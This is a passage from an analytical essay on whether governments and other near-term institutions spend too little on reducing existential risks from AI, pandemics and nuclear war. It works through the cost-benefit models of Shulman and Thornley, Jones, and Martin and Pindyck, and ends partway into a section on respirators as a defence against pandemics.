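# Do Near-Term Institutions Spend Too Little on Existential Risk, and What Should Longtermists Do About It?

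## The question and the terms it uses

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for instance by killing everyone or by causing a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The causes researchers discuss most are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, have written much of the case for preventing such events. Baum (2015) observed in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* that most of that literature appeals to what humanity stands to lose over thousands or millions of years.

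It is not obvious why the job of reducing existential risk should fall to longtermists. An event that kills everyone kills the people alive at the time, who have an ordinary interest in not dying. Governments already pay for safer roads and cleaner air to slightly reduce their citizens' risk of death, and they can justify this without mentioning the distant future. If a catastrophe in the next few decades is at all likely, and money can make it less likely, the same reasoning should justify spending on prevention.

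In the surveys of *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), 92.4 per cent of participants said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, so fatalism does not seem to explain any underspending. They thought governments the most able to act, with an average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale against 4.9 for companies. Economists may be partly to blame. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, argued in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that they have neglected human extinction because their tools suit small changes and risks that they can price, though he would still keep cost-benefit analysis.

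Several economists and philosophers think near-term institutions neglect their own interests by spending too little on existential risk. A near-term institution is a government, company or foundation that bases its decisions on the interests of people alive now. It underinvests when it spends less on a risk than its own standard of benefit would justify, and the gap is the difference between the two amounts.

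### Whose interests count

Whether spending on existential risk is too low can depend on whose interests count. The national standard counts only the present citizens of one country. The present-world standard counts everyone alive now, and the all-generations standard also counts everyone who could live later.

Suppose a country of 100 million people could spend $50 billion to build a disease-monitoring system that would lower the chance of human extinction next year by 1 in 100,000.

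| Standard | People counted | Expected lives saved | Assumed value per life | Worth paying up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 100 million | 1,000 | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Present-world | 8 billion | 80,000 | $1 million | $80 billion |
| All-generations | about 1 trillion | 10 million | $1 million | $10 trillion |

The value per life drops in the second row because most of the world is poorer than the invented country and can pay less for safety. If the system costs $50 billion, it fails the national standard, but a group of countries sharing the cost should build it. At $200 billion, only someone who counts future generations would want it. Shulman and Thornley describe a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a $1 trillion measure that costs too much for the United States alone but is worth funding for a coalition.

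The last row rests on the premise that it would be an immense loss if people who could have existed never do, which many people reject. Shulman and Thornley add that this premise would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk, and that no democracy would accept such sacrifices for long. Almost any budget looks too small by the all-generations standard, so a shortfall on that measure is little evidence that a government is failing its own citizens.

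The choice of standard can change the answer greatly, as a calculation in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* shows. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the century's risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 per cent. They put the loss from extinction at 10^16 years of life, nearly all of them in the future. If the risk is 8 in 100,000 per century, the top of the range in their lowest-risk model, each year of life saved costs $31. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, with 50 years left each, the loss falls to 4 × 10^11 years and the cost rises to about $780,000 per year of life. That is far above the $50,000 that American health researchers often cite as a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. But their highest-risk model allows a risk of 2 per cent per century, which brings the cost for present people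 alone down to about $3,100, well below that threshold. The spending therefore looks cost-effective at either level of risk if future generations count, but if only present people count, the conclusion depends on how large the risk is.

### Definitions and their arithmetic

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Most such events need not be existential, because a civilisation that recovers, even after many millennia, has kept its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent. On those figures, roughly one such war in fifty would be existential, though people alive today have reason to fear any full-scale nuclear war.

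Derek Parfit, another philosopher, thought most people misjudge this distinction. Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), retells his comparison between a war that kills 99.9 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody. The two sound alike, but the survivors of the lesser war could rebuild and have descendants for thousands of years. (Yglesias counts 70 million survivors, which is about what a 99 per cent death toll would leave.)

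William MacAskill, the philosopher who did most to popularise longtermism, distinguished two versions of it in a reply to Scott Alexander's essay *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Plain longtermism holds that we should do much more to protect the interests of future generations, and strong longtermism holds that protecting those interests is *the* key moral priority of our time.

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate it from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure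 for 2021 was $11.8 million. A measure passes a cost-benefit test if its benefits, with lives saved valued at figures like these, exceed its cost.

Analysts also discount benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in standard US guidance, $1 million of benefit in ten years counts as $1 million ÷ 1.07^10, or about $508,000 today. At 3 per cent, a billion lives saved 500 years from now count as much as about 380 saved today. Ordinary people seem to discount even more steeply. Johannesson and Johansson, whose 1996 study Baum cites, found an annual rate of 8 per cent for lives saved a century ahead, which makes some 2,200 of those lives equal to one now. Longtermists object to discounting welfare itself. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) holds that a person's welfare should carry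 the same weight whenever it occurs, which economists call a zero rate of pure time preference. One can accept that and still discount money, because later generations will probably be richer.

Per cent and percentage points are easy to confuse, and confusing them here changes the estimated value of reducing risk by a factor of about six. If the risk of extinction this century is one in six, or 16.7 per cent, then cutting it by 1 per cent leaves 16.5 per cent, while cutting it by 1 percentage point leaves 15.7 per cent. The podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021) puts the cost of the death of all Americans at $1,300 trillion, using a cautious $4 million per life. By that estimate, the smaller cut is worth about $2.2 trillion and the larger one $13 trillion.

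Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or hour, given what others already spend. It tends to fall as spending rises, because each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with an engineered pathogen. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and an early-warning network would halve the chance that an outbreak causes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, adding the other would reduce it by only 0.25 points at the same cost.

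### The argument before 2023

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, argued in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, according to Baum's summary, that some measures against extinction are worth their cost even if only the current generation and its immediate successor matter. He later illustrated the reasoning with tsunamis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). If a tsunami like the 2004 Indian Ocean disaster kills 250,000 people once a century, that averages 2,500 deaths a year, and a year's protection should cost less than a year's share of the loss.

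For risks whose probability nobody knows, Posner divided yearly spending on the risk by the loss if the disaster happened. This gives the yearly probability at which that spending would make sense. About $4 million a year went on asteroids at the time. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3,000 trillion at $2 million per life. The spending therefore made sense only if the yearly chance of a strike was around 1 in 750 million, but the estimate he used was 1 in 250,000.

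In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) found this conclusion persuasive but the method shaky. Posner compared total spending with total loss, but the right level of spending depends on how much the next dollar lowers the probability. If nothing available works, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the disaster. In Parson's algebra, spending E lowers the probability P of a loss L, and each extra 1 per cent of spending lowers P by *a* per cent. The best level of spending is then E = *a* × P × L, so Posner's ratio E/L equals the true probability only if *a* is 1. Establishing underinvestment therefore requires showing that affordable measures reduce the risk, as well as that the risk is large.

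According to Shulman and Thornley, Jason Matheny's 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction mixes two standards by valuing prevention on longtermist assumptions and then comparing the result with thresholds from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A government that funded everything that passed this test would soon spend more than most of its citizens would tolerate.

Baum reviewed the known catastrophic risks and asked which countermeasures need an appeal to the far future. He concluded that most do not, because the disaster could come soon or because the measure has other benefits. Better public health systems, for example, help against every outbreak. The exceptions were steps that require large sacrifices, such as giving up a promising technology or keeping island nations under permanent quarantine. Baum thought people could probably address a large majority of the total risk for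 reasons they already have, but his survey was qualitative and he had no figures to support that estimate.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, among other risks. Ord is a longtermist, but his estimates were high enough to alarm people with no interest in later centuries. Shulman made a similar point in a 2021 interview, arguing that the case for prioritising these risks is factual and doesn't depend on a philosophical view about the size of the future.

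By 2022 some sympathetic writers were asking whether longtermism was any help at all. Alexander, a widely read blogger, argued that telling people unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know" is a better pitch than discussing the moral status of people in the year 30,000. He constructed a case in which the philosophy matters, where the choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only the living is indifferent, while a longtermist strongly prefers to stop the war. He then rejected the example as contrived, because nobody is ever offered the poverty option. He thought a more realistic comparison was with good charities, which could save 7,000 lives for about $30 million. That matches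 a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse, and he expected, without giving evidence, that $30 million would buy a good deal more safety than that.

Yglesias, a political journalist, made much the same point. If researchers on a bed-net programme found a new malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes, they would need to convince people that it was real, but not to convert them to the worldview that motivated their research. He also reported a dissent from the forecaster Eli Lifland, who had tested such arguments and concluded that one does need to count future people to *prioritise* existential risk. Yglesias replied that talk of a single top priority is "a little bit fake", because most people run out of useful things to do about AI risk very quickly.

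They may both be right, because they apply different standards. The charities in Alexander's comparison save a life for roughly $4,300, while the US Department of Transportation will pay $11.8 million to save one, about 2,700 times as much. A measure can easily meet a rich government's standard and still be a poor use of money for a foundation that wants to help as many living people as possible. The claim that near-term institutions underinvest is therefore strongest for governments of rich countries and much weaker for charities that could buy bed nets instead.

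MacAskill's reply to Alexander accepted that a sane world would do far more about these risks even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he doubted that longtermists and everyone else would keep agreeing, and called their agreement "a very fragile state of affairs", which could change as more money and attention arrived. His worry applies only if institutions now spend less than near-term interests justify, which depends on the size of the risks and on whether affordable measures reduce them. The causes of this gap matter because ignorance can disappear after one frightening year, whereas a country's reluctance to pay for benefits that go mostly to foreigners may not. The speed at which the gap closes also matters, because a longtermist who pays today for work that a government would have funded next year has only made it happen a year earlier, and might have done better to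 fund something that no government ever will.

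## How much people alive today would pay to reduce the risk

Most of the economic case for underinvestment rests on two calculations. Shulman and Thornley price a programme of measures for the United States. Jones (2025) calculates what share of national income would be worth spending on the risk from AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Both calculations value a death in a catastrophe much as the US government values a death on the road, and neither depends on giving any weight to future generations.

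### A programme for the United States

Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85 per cent per decade. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the fewer than 9 billion people alive, so each person's chance of dying in one this decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85 per cent, or 1.03 per cent. About 6 per cent of Americans will die of something else first, which lowers an American's risk to roughly 1 per cent. An American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same decade is about a tenth of that.

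The nuclear part of the estimate assumes that a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, most of them through famine after smoke from burning cities ruined harvests. Luisa Rodriguez estimated 5.5 billion expected famine deaths from a war between the United States and Russia. Some scientists doubt that the smoke would do so much damage, and Shulman himself expects fewer deaths, though still billions on average. However, Ord's 3 per cent leaves out engineered pandemics that would kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects, and including them would raise the estimate. Spreading the risk evenly over decades is also debatable, because AI and biotechnology may become more dangerous later in the century, though the world may also be better prepared by then.

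The programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, research on AI safety, and taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert. Its largest new item is a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would search wastewater and waterways for genetic traces of a spreading pathogen.

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, at the rate in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
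| Nucleic Acid Observatory covering the United States | $122.4 billion |
| Larger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance research | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round this up to a ceiling of $400 billion. Biosecurity makes up 94 per cent of the listed cost and AI 3 per cent, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures.

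They then assume that the programme would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the risk. To make this plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that all fit our evidence about this one. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they regard as a low bar.

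Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount at 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if the government paid the whole cost on the first day and got the whole benefit on the last, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share is about $517 billion. The programme passes the test even if nobody born after today counts, but its benefits are then only 1.3 times its costs.

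These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and that change alone raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. If the analyst also uses the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion and the ratio passes 20. Neither ratio includes the lives of foreigners or the benefit of preventing smaller disasters. One could also argue for valuing these deaths above road deaths, because the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both advised using a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidents, reasoning that cancer is a worse way to die.

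### How old the risk estimates are

Ord published his figures in 2020, and most of the other estimates that Shulman and Thornley cite are also several years old. For nuclear war they use Rodriguez's 2019 average of expert forecasts and a 2008 estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who considered only wars that begin like the Cuban Missile Crisis. For pandemics they use a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. For AI they cite a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose median answer was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their only estimates from 2025 come from Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions.

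The table puts these on a common scale by assuming that each risk stays constant over the period of the forecast.

| Event | Forecaster and year | Estimate | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | Ord, 2020 | 5% in 100 years | 0.5% |
| US–Russia nuclear war | Rodriguez, 2019 | 0.38% a year | 3.7% |
| US–Russia war from a Cuba-like crisis | Hellman, 2008 | 0.02–0.5% a year | 0.2–4.9% |
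| Thermonuclear war | Metaculus, 2025 | 11% before 2070 | 2.6% |
| Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | Ord, 2020 | 3% in 100 years | 0.3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pandemic | Conference survey, 2008 | 2% before 2100 | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogen cuts population by 10% or more | Metaculus, 2025 | 7.6% by 2100 | 1.0% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | Ord, 2020 | 10% in 100 years | 1.0% |
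| Existential catastrophe from AI | Carlsmith, 2021 | over 10% before 2070 | over 2.1% |

The 2025 estimates for war and pandemics are higher than Ord's, but they cover milder events. Metaculus counts a war as thermonuclear if two countries each detonate 50 sizeable weapons outside their own territory, or three countries each detonate ten, which is far fewer than the arsenals hold. Its pandemic estimate covers any engineered disease that kills about 800 million people. The newer estimates therefore give no reason to lower Ord's, but they also don't show that his are too low.

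The AI risk estimates are the most out of date, given what has happened since. Jones relies on a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2025) warned that such answers depend on how the questions are worded and that respondents have trouble with small probabilities. He also quoted critics who think the survey's sponsors framed its questions around doom.

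Other forecasters gave much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and some "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the superforecasters at 0.38 per cent, or about 0.05 per cent per decade. The superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That is a reason to doubt their judgement of how soon powerful AI would arrive, but less of a reason to doubt their judgement of how dangerous it will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found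 that the two groups did equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records don't settle which estimate of extinction risk to believe.

### What share of national income?

Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, which suggests a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. He puts little weight on the comparison because there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that people would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a death rate of 0.44 per cent.

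Jones's second starting point is the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, an average American would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 per cent risk of death. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, because a life is valued at many years of income. Spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year. But the $100,000 is for removing the whole risk, and real measures would remove only some of it, so he built a model to allow for that.

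In the model, one person stands for everyone. She has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period AI kills everybody with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it does not, she enjoys a future worth V. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending,

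u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the expected future life that one more dollar of safety would preserve. If the two differ, she can do better by moving a dollar from one use to the other. Jones rearranges this into a condition on s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. American consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million gives a v of about 180. With an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right side is 0.018, so she should spend about 1.8 per cent of her income.

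That shortcut takes η as given. For the full calculation Jones needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk, and he assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx)

where N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how far their money goes. The first term is the risk that no amount of money can remove. The second shrinks as spending grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. He sets αN equal to −T × ln(1 − ξ), using two of the inputs below.

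| Input | Meaning | Main value | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that money can remove | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| v | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| θ | How fast extra consumption loses its appeal | 2 | fixed |
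| β | Discount factor | 0.99 per year | fixed |
| W | Value placed on future generations | 0 | 0 in the main run |

Jones notes in his slides that, with the main values, spending an entire year's GDP on safety would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Even under this pessimistic assumption, the person in his solution spends 15.8 per cent of her income on safety in each of the ten years. He then changes one input at a time.

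| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main values | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
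| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the first five inputs at random from the ranges above. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. Letting the initial risk range up to 10 per cent raised the average to 20.7 per cent and lowered the proportion of runs at zero to 12.8 per cent. Counting one future generation of the same size as the present one gave an average of 18.4 per cent, with 15 per cent of runs at zero.

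The zeros come from runs in which the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Jones shows that spending nothing is best when ξ × T × WTP is less than 1, where WTP (willingness to pay) is the number of years of income the person would give up to remove all the removable risk. With the main values, WTP is about 0.6, so the product is about 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If either ξ or φ were five times smaller, the product would fall to about 0.6 and she should spend nothing.

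### A problem with the units

The model's results are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting figure of $100,000. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' income, or $134,000. This lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The discrepancy seems to come from the length of the period. Jones's formula for the risk includes the effect of all ten years of spending, but his condition for the best share counts only one year of lost consumption. If both cover ten years, T drops out of the test for zero spending, which becomes ξ × WTP < 1. The main values then give 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best amount to spend is nothing. Removing all the removable risk is worth 60 per cent of a year's income to her, but spending a whole year's income would remove only half of that risk. Even the first dollar,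 which does more good than later ones, brings her only about 42 cents of benefit.

The same correction would reduce the result to zero in most of the 10 million simulated cases. The March 2025 draft and the August 2025 slides contain the same results, so the headline shares of 8 and 16 per cent are not good evidence of underinvestment. Jones still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

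The broader argument can still hold after the correction, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective. If the other inputs keep their main values, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the best amount to spend is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Five per cent is also the lower of the two medians in the survey Jones cites, although the researchers were not estimating the risk for a single decade. Spending could also be far more effective than Jones assumes, at least at first. His formula ties the value of the first billion dollars to what a year's GDP would achieve, and nobody has experience of spending on that scale.

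Growiec and Prettner (2025) built a similar model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They also found that a representative person would spend very large sums to reduce the risk from AI, and that in some scenarios she would prefer that nobody developed transformative AI at all.

### When there is more than one catastrophe

Both calculations cover a single programme or risk by itself, but governments face several possible catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2015) proved in *Averting Catastrophes* that preventing all of them can be a mistake, even when preventing each one alone would be worth its cost. This is because paying for a large programme makes society poorer, which makes the next programme more painful to pay for.

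Suppose two disasters are each certain to halve future consumption unless someone prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and in the future. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption in the two periods, so a given loss reduces welfare more when people have less.

| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
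| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40 per cent of their consumption to prevent either disaster, which is more than the 35 per cent it costs. But they would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both. Once they have prevented one, preventing the other is worth a third of their remaining consumption, which is less than the 35 per cent it costs. The best policy is therefore to prevent only one disaster, even though the two are identical.

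Martin and Pindyck turn this into a general rule, which they summarise as "benefits add, costs multiply". For each disaster they convert the amount people would pay into a gain in welfare, B, and the actual cost into a loss, K. Society should then choose the set of disasters that gives the largest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Under this rule, the natural policy of dealing with the worst threat first can be wrong. In one of their examples, the first of three disasters has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and the other two each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. Preventing only the first scores 2/1.5, or 1.33, and preventing all three scores 1.37. Preventing only the second and third scores highest, at 1.41.

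They also applied the rule to rough figures for seven real threats: a major virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Because most people would pay much more to avoid a 5 per cent chance of dying than a 5 per cent loss of income, they treated the death of a given share of people as equivalent to a loss of consumption about five times as large. With moderate aversion to risk, people would give up 16 per cent of consumption to eliminate the virus. The separate amounts for the seven threats add up to 46 per cent, but people would give up only 34 per cent to eliminate them all. All the threats except earthquakes and climate change were worth preventing. With stronger aversion to risk, climate change was also worth preventing, but bioterrorism and storms no longer were. Martin and Pindyck call the inputs speculative, but their later paper, *Welfare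 Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), again found that people would pay at least 10 per cent of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

This is a serious complication for spending on the scale of Jones's results. A government that spent 16 per cent of GDP on AI safety would then have to assess spending on pandemics against the income it had left. The complication makes almost no difference to Shulman and Thornley's programme, which costs at most $40 billion a year, or about 0.14 per cent of American GDP.

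Extinction also differs from the disasters in these examples. Someone who may lose half her income in a second disaster has more reason to prevent the first, because she will need the money more. But someone who may die in a nuclear war has slightly less reason to pay for protection from AI, because she may not live to benefit from it. Jones notes that modellers can include this effect in the discount factor, and that it matters little if the other risks are small.

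### Which input matters most

Shulman and Thornley's calculation has only a few inputs. The table starts from their cautious version and changes one input at a time to show how each affects the result.

| Change | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Count only Americans alive now | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Cost is $319.6 billion | $646 billion | 2.0 |
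| Discount at 3% | $945 billion | 2.4 |
| Life worth $11.8 million | $1,089 billion | 2.7 |
| Value each healthy year of life at $100,000 | $412 billion | 1.0 |
| Value each healthy year of life at $50,000 | $206 billion | 0.5 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points | $3,230 billion | 8.1 |
| Risk falls by 0.05 points | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| Risk falls by 0.01 points | $65 billion | 0.2 |

Changing the discount rate can at most double the result. The value placed on life matters more, because health economists use lower values than transport regulators do. At the traditional $50,000 for a year of healthy life, the programme fails the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that this threshold dates from the mid-1990s, and that adjusting it for inflation and economic growth alone would raise it above $100,000, where the programme just passes.

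The official figures for the value of a life may not apply to extinction, because they come from risks that leave everyone else alive. Lashkari questioned whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked for evidence in US spending on asteroids. She estimated that about $3 billion of spending had lowered the chance that an asteroid wipes out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a person with 30 years left to live. At $0.75 million per life, Shulman and Thornley's programme would return only 17 cents for each dollar spent.

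Chevalier's figure does not show that Americans place a low value on avoiding extinction, because spending would also be low if they valued it highly and their government underinvested. She also thinks the public may find such small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60 per cent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 per cent thought NASA should not work on it.

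In Shulman and Thornley's formula, the benefit depends only on how many percentage points of risk the programme removes. A cut of 0.1 points is worth the same whether the risk falls from 1.85 per cent to 1.75 or from 0.2 per cent to 0.1. The total risk still limits how large a cut anyone can plausibly claim. If it is 1.85 per cent a decade, the programme has to remove about a twentieth of it to achieve a 0.1-point cut. On the superforecasters' figure of 0.05 per cent a decade for extinction from AI, even eliminating that risk entirely would not achieve such a cut, and nearly all of the benefit would have to come from preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

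The conclusion depends most on how much risk each dollar removes. With the other cautious inputs unchanged, a $400 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points. In Jones's model, with his main values, the same money would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 points. That is a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption and a hundredth of the cut they think most realistic. No plausible change in the discount rate or the official value of life could close that gap, and neither paper bases its figure on evidence about particular measures. Jones says in his slides that $100 billion a year for AI safety, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, is "straightforward" to justify. At $7.5 million per life, ten years of that spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.04 points to be worth its cost. For comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on limiting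 climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP.

The biosecurity measures can also be justified without forecasting anything unprecedented. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the chance in any year is about 1 per cent. If the measures lowered it to 0.8 per cent, they would save $32 billion a year on average. They cost about $30 billion a year, so they would pay for themselves even if there were no chance of a pandemic that kills billions.

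## Whether cheap ways to reduce the risk exist

Nobody has observed a global catastrophe, so we can't measure how much a programme lowers the chance of one. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is therefore a judgement, and their thought experiment does little to support it. They ask whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds that fit our evidence, which is the same as asking whether the probability is 1 in 1,000. The rewording may help people who find small probabilities hard to picture, but it adds no information about vaccines, missiles or AI. It also makes the claim sound more modest than it is, because by their own estimate only 18 or 19 of those thousand worlds suffer a catastrophe this decade, and the programme would have to prevent one of those catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley admit that a full defence would need more detail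 than they had room for, and that experts disagree about what their nuclear measures would do.

In comments on an online version of Shulman and Thornley's chapter, Ord objected that officials usually disapprove of basing large funding decisions on speculative estimates, and that each extra dollar should pass a cost-benefit test, as well as the average dollar. If the most effective half of the $400 billion achieved nine-tenths of the risk reduction, then on the cautious figures the first $200 billion would bring $581 billion of benefit. The second $200 billion would bring only $65 billion, so the government should not spend it. Thornley replied that every item would plausibly pass with less cautious inputs, and that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the estimates may be biased upward, because people who choose to work on a risk tend to be those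 who think they can reduce it.

### Respirators, sequencing and clean air

The best evidence about particular measures concerns physical defences against pandemics. Andrew Snyder-Beattie co-wrote the 2017 biosecurity estimate and now runs biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *The four pillars*, he argues that an attacker can choose among countless pathogens, but each must still enter a human body. He would start with masks because the lungs are the hardest route to block.

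He favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber half-mask with replaceable filters. In tests on wearers, surgical masks reduce the particles a person inhales by a factor of less than 10, and sometimes less than 2. Disposable N95 masks mostly reduce them by a factor of 10 to 100, and properly worn elastomeric respirators consistently by more than 100. If two people meet and both wear respirators that also filter the air they breathe out, the two factors of 100 multiply to 10,000.

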